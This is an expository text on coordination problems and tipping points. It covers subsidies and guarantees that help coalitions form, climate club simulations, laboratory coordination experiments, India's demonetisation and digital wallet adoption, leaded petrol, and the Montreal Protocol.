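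Heijmans proves that only one set of payments makes players switch at exactly the point the sponsor chose. More generous payments make them join in worse conditions too. In the ten-player example, paying each of the six players 3.5 would raise the dividing line from *c* = 5.5 to *c* = 9. For *c* between 8 and 9, the large coalition would form but collapse as soon as the payments stopped. Heijmans warns that a sponsor may also back the wrong option. The US Navy's early preference for light-water nuclear reactors helped that design dominate the industry, although Heijmans cites evidence that two rival designs were better.

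Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems*, instead found that the cheapest subsidies for achieving a given chance of success go to players who benefit others a great deal but benefit little from others. In Heijmans's account, their best policy covers the full costs of some players and pays the rest nothing. Heijmans attributes the difference between this policy and the one in *Unraveling Coordination Problems* to what the sponsor knows. Sákovics and Steiner's sponsor knows that success is worth having but not how many players it requires, while the sponsor in *Unraveling Coordination Problems* does not know in advance whether it will be best for everyone to join.

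Equal payments are also much less effective if players respond to the current membership instead of guessing what others will do. An outsider who sees only three members will not join for a payment of 1. If each of the six reconsiders once a year and occasionally makes mistakes (noise level *η* = 0.5), the small coalition still lasts about 650 years on average. A payment of 2 each reduces this to about 11 years, but costs 12 if all six join. Equal payments are therefore better for launching something new than for changing an established pattern.

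### Guaranteeing the benefits of a full coalition

A sponsor can also promise to pay only if too few players join. Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, pointed out that a government can be useful even if it pays nothing in equilibrium, because one equilibrium is better for everyone than the others.

In the ten-player example, each of players 4 to 9 has eight fellow members in the large coalition. The sponsor promises to pay any of them who joins the difference between eight and the number of fellow members that player actually has. A player who joins then gets 8 − 6.5 = 1.5 whatever the others do, and a player who stays out gets nothing, so all six join and the sponsor owes nothing. If only one joined, that player would have three fellow members and the sponsor would owe 5.

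A smaller guarantee could cover only the recruits' losses, plus a tiny amount to make joining worthwhile. The table compares the offers without these tiny amounts. For ranked payments, it assumes that players at the top of the ranking join first.

| Offer to players 4 to 9 | Payoff to a lone recruit | Sponsor's cost if three join | Sponsor's cost if all six join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked payments | 0 | 7.5 | 8 |
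| Equal payments of 3.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 21 |
| Equal payments of 1 | −2.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Guarantee against losses | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Guarantee of full benefits | 1.5 | 9 | 0 |

Heijmans calls a guarantee of full benefits a network subsidy and compares it to insurance. In the earlier example with five countries, the subsidy pays each user the difference between the actual cost of clean energy and 6, the cost per user when all five have switched. Countries then switch whenever the benefit *b* of each adoption is above 4. With small private doubts and no subsidy, they switch only when *b* is above 6. The subsidy removes their doubts about one another, and no country receives a payment once all five have switched.

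However, the guarantee does not solve the free-rider problem, which still prevents a worthwhile switch when *b* is between 0.8 and 4. Heijmans therefore adds a tax of 3.2 on fossil energy, which makes every country switch whenever *b* is above 0.8. Nobody then pays the tax, because nobody uses fossil energy. If *b* is below 0.8, countries rightly keep fossil energy but pay the tax.

A sponsor can even charge for membership. In the ten-player example, players 4 to 9 would each pay an entry fee of up to 1.5 in return for the full guarantee, because they would still be no worse off than if they stayed out.

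### Why a guarantee might fail

A guarantee costs the sponsor nothing only if the players believe it. A lone recruit with the full guarantee loses 3.5 if the sponsor breaks its promise and gains 1.5 if it pays, so the recruit expects to gain from joining only if it thinks the sponsor is more than 70% likely to pay. Under the guarantee against losses, a lone recruit must be almost certain of payment, because it would gain only a tiny amount even if the sponsor paid. Reserves of 9 would cover the largest possible bill under the full guarantee, which arises when exactly three of the six players join. Heijmans also describes a scheme in which taxes on other players always cover the subsidies, so the sponsor does not need reserves.

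The sponsor also needs to know the players' costs. Suppose one of players 4 to 9 secretly has a cost of 12 and stays out despite the full guarantee. The other five join and have seven fellow members each, so the sponsor owes them 1 each, or 5 in total. The sponsor could then end the guarantee, because each of the five would still gain 0.5 by staying. If two players have a cost of 12, the other four have only six fellow members each. The sponsor then owes 8 in total, and the four would leave if it ended the guarantee.

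Guarantees can also make people careless. Members have less reason to make the coalition valuable if the sponsor makes up any shortfall in their earnings. The sponsor can reduce this problem by basing payments on the number of members instead. Shen and Zou (2018), in *Intervention with Screening in Global Games*, propose a different solution, a programme that players enter only if their private signals are neither very good nor very bad. These players' decisions are the most in doubt, and their participation also makes others more confident. Shen and Zou find that the programme costs less than a conventional government guarantee and gives players less incentive to be careless.

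Finally, the large coalition must be able to sustain itself. If *c* were 8.5, each of players 4 to 9 would lose 0.5 even with eight fellow members, so a guarantee of full benefits would attract none of them. A sponsor could keep all six in by paying each just over 0.5, or just over 3 in total, but would have to keep paying permanently, not just until the coalition had formed. This might still be worthwhile, because players 1 to 3 each gain 6 from the large coalition.

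### When the sponsor can stop

When *c* is 6.5, the sponsor can withdraw its support once five of players 4 to 9 have joined, because each then has seven fellow members. With only four, all of them would want to leave.

How quickly players join can therefore matter more than the size of any one payment. Suppose payoffs recur every year and the sponsor covers the recruits' losses. If five players join in the first year, the sponsor pays almost nothing. If they join one per year, it pays 3.5 in the first year, 5 in the second, 4.5 in the third and 2 in the fourth, or 15 in total.

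*Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization* (2014) reaches the same conclusion for a large population. A temporary subsidy cannot change the final level of adoption if there is only one equilibrium. If both zero and full adoption are stable, the subsidy needs to last only until adoption passes the boundary between them.

Dong and Wu work out such a policy for their model of government bonds. Each user gets a benefit *bA* from bonds of quality *b* when a share *A* of institutions use them, and the government adds a matching transfer of λbA. This has the same effect on users as raising the quality to (1 + λ)b. A network too small to grow without support will then grow if (1 + λ)b is above the quality that a network of its size needs.

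In the earlier numerical example, a network that starts with 10% of institutions needs a quality above 3.33, so if the actual quality is 2.5, λ must be more than one third. The government can stop paying once adoption passes the critical mass of 20%, because adoption then continues to 80% without help.

| Matching rate λ | Time to grow from 10% to 20% if institutions reconsider once a year on average | Relative total cost |
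|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1.5 years | 100 |
| 100% | about 0.5 years | 81 |

The higher rate costs less in total because the government pays it for a much shorter time. A sponsor who chooses a low rate to save money can therefore spend more.

Dong and Wu also consider a permanent transfer. When an institution starts to use the bonds, it benefits existing users by *bA* in total, but it ignores this when it decides. A matching rate of 100% pays it exactly this amount, so the potential becomes equal to the total benefits of the network minus its costs. In the long run, logit choices then lead to the level of adoption that is best for the institutions as a group. At a quality of 2.5, this is about 96% instead of 80%. (Dong and Wu assume that the government can raise the money without distorting other decisions.)

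In the example, adoption cannot last without support if quality is below 2, although a network would be worth having at any quality above about 1.09. Between these two values, a temporary transfer would be wasted, but a permanent one could be worthwhile.

A coalition that survives without support may still be fragile. In the repaired version of Heal and Kunreuther's second example, one player can tip everyone else into joining, but if any one member then left for good, all the others would follow. In the ten-player example, two departures among players 4 to 9 are enough to start a collapse when *c* is 6.5. A sponsor might therefore keep a guarantee in place after the coalition forms, since it costs nothing while everyone stays.

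### Simulations of climate clubs

Countries differ far more than players 4 to 9, so researchers have used computer simulations to study whether a small climate club could grow. One simulation has 141 participants, counting the European Union as one. Members must spend at least 1% of their GDP on cutting emissions. A few enthusiastic participants start the club, and others join only if it benefits them. In the main version, universal membership would avoid climate damage worth three times its cost.

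Members also give one another better access to their markets, a benefit that grows with the combined size of the other members' economies, though each increase in size adds less. The simulation covered several founding groups, including the United States, the European Union and China, alone and together, and the thirty countries most vulnerable to climate change. The table expresses trade benefits as what the United States and the European Union would each gain from a club of the two.

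| Trade benefits, as a share of GDP | Result |
|---|---|
| None | three founding groups stayed together, but nobody joined them |
| about 0.3% | every group except China alone lasted, and China joined all the clubs it had not founded |
| about 0.6% | the European Union attracted China, India and Indonesia; the United States attracted China and India |
| about 0.75% | everyone joined, unless the founders were China alone or the thirty vulnerable countries |

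At the highest level of trade benefits, membership is worth more than its 1% cost once the other members produce more than 55% of the world's output. The remaining countries then face a coordination problem, and a club that passes this point can attract nearly all of them in a cascade. But this level is optimistic, since the estimated gains from a real trade agreement between the United States and the European Union are 0.2% to 0.5% of GDP. With gains of that size, the simulated clubs attracted only a few large emitters.

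Members could also offer to cut their own emissions further if another country joined. With trade benefits of about 0.6%, such offers enlarged every club to cover around 80% of global emissions. They rarely helped without trade benefits. The United States or the European Union could attract China this way, but the club then collapsed because its founder would have been better off with no club.

These results assume that members keep their promises and that founders are willing to lose money at first. They also depend on how much damage climate change causes. When the simulation halved this damage, countries cooperated little unless trade benefits were large. The founders' economic weight mattered more than their number. Even with the highest trade benefits, the thirty vulnerable countries attracted only China, while the European Union alone attracted everyone.

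## Testing the predictions in experiments and real cases

People or countries may join a coalition in quick succession without influencing one another, for example because a new technology became cheap for all of them or a discovery alarmed them all. Better evidence for the theory would be a measured gain from joining that rises with membership, different outcomes among groups with the same payoffs, or a change in membership that outlasts its cause.

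Each kind of evidence has limits. Even if the gain from joining rises with the number of members, a small coalition can't last if the gain is positive at every size, because outsiders will keep joining. Groups with different outcomes may differ in ways that researchers have overlooked. A change may last because of a one-off cost rather than network effects, as when a shop keeps using a card reader because it has already paid for it.

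In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs, so they can make the gain rise and watch which equilibrium people reach. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to infer the payoffs from people's choices.

### Seven buyers of a network good

Etziony and Weiss (2001), in *Coordination and Critical Mass in a Network Market*, asked groups of seven students in Israel to decide repeatedly whether to buy a good that became more valuable as more of them bought it. The students sat at separate screens and did not know who else was in their group. In one version, the good was worth the same to everyone. It was worth nothing to a lone buyer, and its value to each buyer rose from 20 to 50, 90, 130, 180 and 230 agorot (hundredths of a shekel) as the number of buyers rose from two to seven.

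| Other buyers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from buying at a price of 30 | −30 | −10 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 70 |
| Gain from buying at a price of 170 | −170 | −150 | −120 | −80 | −40 | 10 | 60 | −70 |

At both prices, everyone buying is an equilibrium, and so is nobody buying. The averaging rule, which treats every number of other buyers as equally likely, predicts that people will buy at prices below 100 but not above.

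The results fit this prediction well. At a price of 30, 86% of students bought in the first round and at least 93% in every later round. At 170, purchases fell almost to zero in twelve of the fourteen groups. In one of the other two groups, all seven members eventually bought, and in the other, two to four people kept buying at a loss.

Past membership predicted purchases much less well. Ten of the groups played at the low price first, and nearly everyone in them was buying when the price went up. A student who expected the other six to continue would have gained 60 by buying again, yet purchases collapsed in all ten groups. At the higher price, buying is profitable only if each of the others is at least about 80% likely to buy, compared with about 20% at the lower price. The price rise apparently made students doubt that the others would keep buying. Romero's experiments found hysteresis,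 so past cooperation can matter, but its effect may not survive a sudden change in payoffs.

In another version, the good was worth more to some students than to others. At a price of 180, players E, F and G would lose even if everyone bought. Without them, D would lose too, and without D, so would C, which leaves only A and B. Each loses 180 by buying alone, but if both buy, A gains 80 and B gains 30. A needs to be 69% confident that B will buy, and B needs to be 86% confident that A will. Because these figures total more than 100%, risk dominance predicts that neither will buy. In five of the six groups, however, both bought in almost every round.

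At a price of 110, the larger equilibrium has five buyers, and groups reached it in more than 70% of rounds. Etziony and Weiss argue that differences between buyers help groups reach it, because hesitant buyers can see that keener ones risk little by buying. At this price, A, B and C each need only one other buyer, while E needs four.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The identical buyers at a price of 170 needed six people to buy, while A and B at 180 needed only each other. Needing fewer buyers may have made coordination easier, whether or not the differences helped.

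Etziony and Weiss also advise sellers to subsidise the buyers who need the most other people to buy too, since everyone already expects keen buyers to buy. Rohlfs had preferred to subsidise keen users because others might leave when the subsidy ended. The experiment included no subsidies, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

### Larger groups and private signals

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied groups of 14 to 16 people. Each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7. A player's earnings in cents were

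60 + 20 × (lowest number in the group) − 10 × (own number).

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Everyone choosing the same number was an equilibrium, whatever the number. In every large group, the lowest choice soon fell to 1 and stayed there, but pairs who kept the same partner usually reached 7.

The potential predicts this failure in large groups. In this game it equals 20 times the lowest number minus 10 times the sum of all the numbers. If fifteen people all raise their choices by one, the potential changes by 20 − 150 = −130, so it is highest when everyone chooses 1. For a pair, the change is 20 − 20 = 0, so the potential is the same at every equilibrium. In pairs, one player could also encourage the other by choosing a high number for a few rounds, an advantage the potential leaves out.

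The theory of global games makes a more exact prediction, which Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Players chose between a safe payoff and a risky one that they received only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions everyone saw the same information about the payoffs, and in others each player saw a separate signal with a small error.

Players generally took the risk only when the payoffs looked good enough. Their cutoffs were closer to the predicted one with private signals than with shared information. With shared information, they took the risk more readily and moved towards the equilibrium that was better for everyone. But the difference was small, and changes in the payoffs moved the cutoffs in the direction the theory predicts.

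Shared information did not make the outcome noticeably harder to predict, even though in theory it allows several equilibria. The global-game cutoff therefore seems to be a useful approximation even when its assumptions about information don't hold. The experiment gives less support to the reasoning behind the theory, since players could have found similar cutoffs by trial and error.

### Voting for a tipping game

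People can sometimes choose which game to play. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) let groups of five German students choose between a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which contributing paid only if enough others contributed. Each group voted four times by simple majority and played five rounds after each vote. Everyone could see how each member voted and whether they contributed.

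The tipping game had two versions, and each group could choose only one of them. Full cooperation earned each player 10 tokens in the prisoner's dilemma and in one version of the tipping game, but only 8 in the other version. The table shows the gain from contributing.

| Other contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
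| Ten-token tipping game | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Eight-token tipping game | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

The tipping points are 1.5 other contributors in the ten-token game and 2.5 in the eight-token game. The averaging rule predicts that everyone will contribute in the ten-token game and nobody will in the eight-token game.

Of the twenty groups offered the ten-token game, eleven chose it in the first vote and all twenty chose it from the second vote on. Their members almost always contributed, and earned between 9.8 and 10 tokens each per round. The groups offered the eight-token game were far more reluctant to choose it.

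| Vote | Groups choosing the eight-token game, out of 20 | Average earnings in that game | Average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none played | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Ten groups tried the eight-token game at some point, and nine were playing it at the end. Each time a group played it, all five members were contributing by the end of the five rounds, although the averaging rule predicts failure.

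The public votes help explain why. Players who do not contribute in the tipping game earn 5 tokens whatever the others do, so Aumann's objection to promises barely applies here. If three people vote for the game, the two opponents can expect three contributors and should contribute too. But each supporter can count on only two other supporters, which is not enough in the eight-token game, so at least one opponent has to reason this way and contribute.

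Groups also chose their own game, and in the eight-token game, people who had voted for it were more likely to contribute in the first round than those who had voted against it. Groups that chose the game may therefore have had more optimistic members, and the groups that rejected it might have failed if they had played it. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt this, partly because people who had voted for the prisoner's dilemma also did better when outvoted. After the last vote, they earned an average of 7.3 tokens in the tipping game, compared with 5.6 for those who got their way.

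Another twenty groups provide a better test, because they had to play both the prisoner's dilemma and the eight-token game before they could vote. Fifteen coordinated in the eight-token game without a vote, and five failed. The same payoffs therefore led to two outcomes, and the better one was more common than the averaging rule suggests. The five groups that failed never chose the eight-token game once they could vote. Thirteen of the twenty groups were playing it at the end, compared with nine when groups had to discover its advantages for themselves.

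Groups that cooperated fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma were slower to leave it, even though they would probably have earned more in the tipping game. Many players blamed their partners instead of the rules. One player would have advised newcomers to choose the prisoner's dilemma and wished them a more cooperative group.

Barrett and Dannenberg see similar reluctance in the history of oil pollution at sea. For more than fifty years, negotiators tried to limit discharges directly. In the 1970s they instead required tankers to keep oil separate from ballast water. This was more expensive but easier to monitor, and ports could turn away tankers that did not comply. As more ports did so, shipowners had more reason to adopt the new design.

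### Linking trade to a public good

In another experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested whether trade penalties could turn a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. Groups of five could keep trade separate from contributions to a public good, or link the two so that contributors and non-contributors stopped trading freely with each other. The gain from contributing was −3 without the link. The link worked like the earlier example of a trade ban, so with *k* other contributors the gain became

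−3 + w(2k − 4),

where *w* is the value of trade with one partner.

When *w* is 3, the gain runs −15, −9, −3, 3, 9, so a player gains only if at least three others contribute. When *w* is 1, it runs −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, so a player gains only if all four others contribute. The average gain is −3 in both cases, so the averaging rule predicts that nobody will contribute.

The experiment also varied how a group could adopt the link. Under one rule, a single vote was enough to impose it, and everyone could still choose whether to contribute. Under the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. The table shows results for twenty groups under each combination.

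| Value of trade and voting rule | Groups with the link after the first vote | Groups with the link after the fourth vote | Contributions in linked groups after the fourth vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, one vote enough | 16 | 16 | 94% |
| High, binding majority | 10 | 19 | 99% |
| Low, one vote enough | 20 | 15 | 72% |
| Low, binding majority | 8 | 15 | 100% |

When one vote was enough and trade was valuable, fifteen of the nineteen groups that tried the link coordinated. When trade was less valuable, all twenty groups tried it and fewer than half coordinated. The averaging rule does not predict this difference because it leaves out how many contributors a player needs.

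Under the one-vote rule, groups that failed to coordinate early usually failed again or gave up the link. When trade was less valuable, groups earned an average of 11.3 tokens per player per round before they could adopt the link and 10.8 after the first vote imposed it, so the link initially made them worse off.

The binding majority worked much like the minimum-participation clause in the ten-player example, so voting for the link could not hurt a player. Many groups still rejected the link at first. When Barrett and Dannenberg kept the majority requirement but removed the commitment, groups did no better than under the one-vote rule, so the commitment seems to have mattered more than the chance to express support.

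In *Luring others into climate action*, Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni describe an experiment in which spillovers to outsiders also affected membership. Members of a coalition had to limit their investment in a profitable but polluting project, and everyone risked heavy losses if the whole group invested too much in it. Large coalitions were more likely when only members received the benefits of working together on clean technology. When outsiders received some of these benefits, they became more willing to adopt the technology. Sharing a technology with outsiders may therefore reduce pollution even if it makes membership less attractive.

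### India's cash shortage

On 8 November 2016, the Indian government cancelled the country's two largest banknotes, which made up 86.4% of the value of cash in circulation. People could deposit the old notes, but banks could not replace them quickly enough. Cash in circulation fell by almost half in November and was close to normal again by February.

Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) used the cash shortage to study a digital wallet in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*. The wallet is a phone app that lets customers pay shops from their bank accounts. Small merchants paid no fees and needed only a phone and a bank account. The number of transactions grew by more than 150% in the first week and roughly doubled every week for the first month. Use of the wallet did not fall back when cash returned.

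Their model gives a merchant a profit of *M* from using cash and

M_e + CX

from using the wallet, where *X* is the share of merchants who use it, *M_e* is the profit from a wallet that nobody else uses and *C* is the strength of complementarity. In one illustration, *M* is normally 1, *M_e* is 0.97 and *C* is 0.06. The wallet then earns more than cash only if over half of merchants use it. A severe cash shortage makes it worthwhile even for a lone user. Merchants switch gradually, and if enough have done so by the time cash returns, others continue to follow. (They also look ahead, so the exact tipping point depends on what they expect.)

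Crouzet and colleagues found that, in the districts with the worst shortages, new merchants kept joining the wallet at a higher rate after the shortage ended. They identified these districts by how much they depended on the bank branches that distributed new notes, which helps to separate the effect of the shortage from national trends. People might also keep using the wallet out of habit, or because they have already learned how it works, but this would not explain the higher rate at which new merchants joined.

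The response was also stronger near cities where many merchants already used the wallet. This fits the prediction that a temporary push works best where adoption is already close to critical mass. Distance from these cities did not predict the use of mobile phones or online loans, so the pattern probably does not reflect general enthusiasm for technology. Crouzet and colleagues estimate that adoption would have been 45% lower in the medium run without complementarity.

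They also calculated that a shortage about half as severe that faded half as quickly would have raised long-run adoption by about 20% and left smaller differences between districts. In the earlier example of government bonds, stronger support for a shorter time was cheaper, but the government kept paying until the network had passed its critical mass. The Indian shortage ended whether or not a district had reached that point. The shortage also did considerable economic harm, so its effect on wallet adoption does not make it a good policy.

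The study provides good evidence of complementarity and of a change that outlasted its cause, but less direct evidence that the same payoffs can support two outcomes. In the model, merchants have only one equilibrium strategy because the supply of cash keeps changing and merchants switch slowly. That strategy can still lead to low or high use under normal cash conditions, depending on how many merchants have already switched.

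Differences between districts are not enough to show that both outcomes can last. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion* that the age of the local population also affects whether Indian businesses adopt mobile payments. Younger customers are more likely to pay by phone, so the shops that serve them have a stronger reason to accept mobile payments. A district with many young people may have more users because its payoffs are different.

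### Leaded petrol

The worldwide switch to unleaded petrol took decades. The United States introduced unleaded petrol widely in the 1970s because lead ruins catalytic converters, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles, stopped only in 2021. Bosetti and colleagues, who repeat Heal and Kunreuther's example of unleaded petrol, wrongly describe other countries as following the United States immediately.

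One country's switch to unleaded petrol could plausibly encourage others to follow. Cars with catalytic converters need unleaded petrol wherever they travel, so a country gains more from selling it when its neighbours have such cars. Carmakers and refineries may also have lower costs when they can sell the same products in several countries.

But removing lead protects a country's own population whatever other countries do. Better medical evidence and cheaper refining could therefore have persuaded many governments to remove it independently. To show complementarity, researchers would need to compare countries with similar health benefits and refining costs and find that those whose neighbours had switched to unleaded petrol gained more by switching. Neither Heal and Kunreuther nor Bosetti and colleagues make this comparison, so leaded petrol remains only a possible example of complementarity.

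### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has a clearer source of complementarity. It limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer and bans trade in them between members and outsiders. As in the earlier example, this ban makes joining more attractive as membership grows.

New technology and side payments could also explain why so many countries joined. To compare these explanations, suppose each of five countries would lose 3 by joining, whatever the others do. The table shows how different policies would change the gain from joining.

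| Other members | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Payment of 4 to each member | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade ban, with trade worth 1 per partner | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Payment and trade ban | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A payment of 4 makes every country join without creating complementarity. A cheaper substitute for the banned chemicals would have the same effect if it reduced each country's cost by 4 regardless of membership. A trade ban instead makes the gain from joining rise with membership, which creates two equilibria, one in which nobody joins and one in which everyone does. With both policies, two members are enough to attract the rest.

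If the payments stopped, every country would leave unless a trade ban were in place. A ban would sustain the full coalition because each member would still gain 1 by staying. The treaty's history provides no test of this difference, because members have kept the trade restrictions in place.

The agreement included side payments and gave developing countries an extra ten years to meet their obligations. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that this delay made the agreement less stable, and derives conditions under which side payments and sanctions together could sustain cooperation. Technology also mattered. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the treaty left companies free to choose among substitutes, and that exporters had more reason to make them as more countries restricted the old chemicals. A fall in costs is a source of complementarity only when it results from wider membership.

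The most direct evidence comes from the dates on which countries ratified the treaty. In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) modelled governments deciding in each period whether to join, and estimated whether one country's membership sped up or delayed others. The model allows the benefits of joining to grow over time, so that countries responding to the same trend are not mistaken for countries influencing one another. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, Wagner found that early ratifications encouraged later ones because of the trade restrictions.

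This supports complementarity more strongly than the treaty's wide membership does, although it depends on the model's assumptions about when governments choose to ratify. It does not show that a small treaty could also have lasted. If payments and cheap substitutes had made joining worthwhile even for the first few countries, the trade ban would have sped up decisions to join without creating a second equilibrium. In the example, raising the payment from 4 to 8 would make the gain from joining positive at every level of membership, although the gain would still rise as more countries joined.

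*Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. In its model, countries can differ, leave treaties and be unsure how much they will gain from others' ratification. In the paper's simulations, measures that strengthen complementarity can bring all countries into a treaty sooner.
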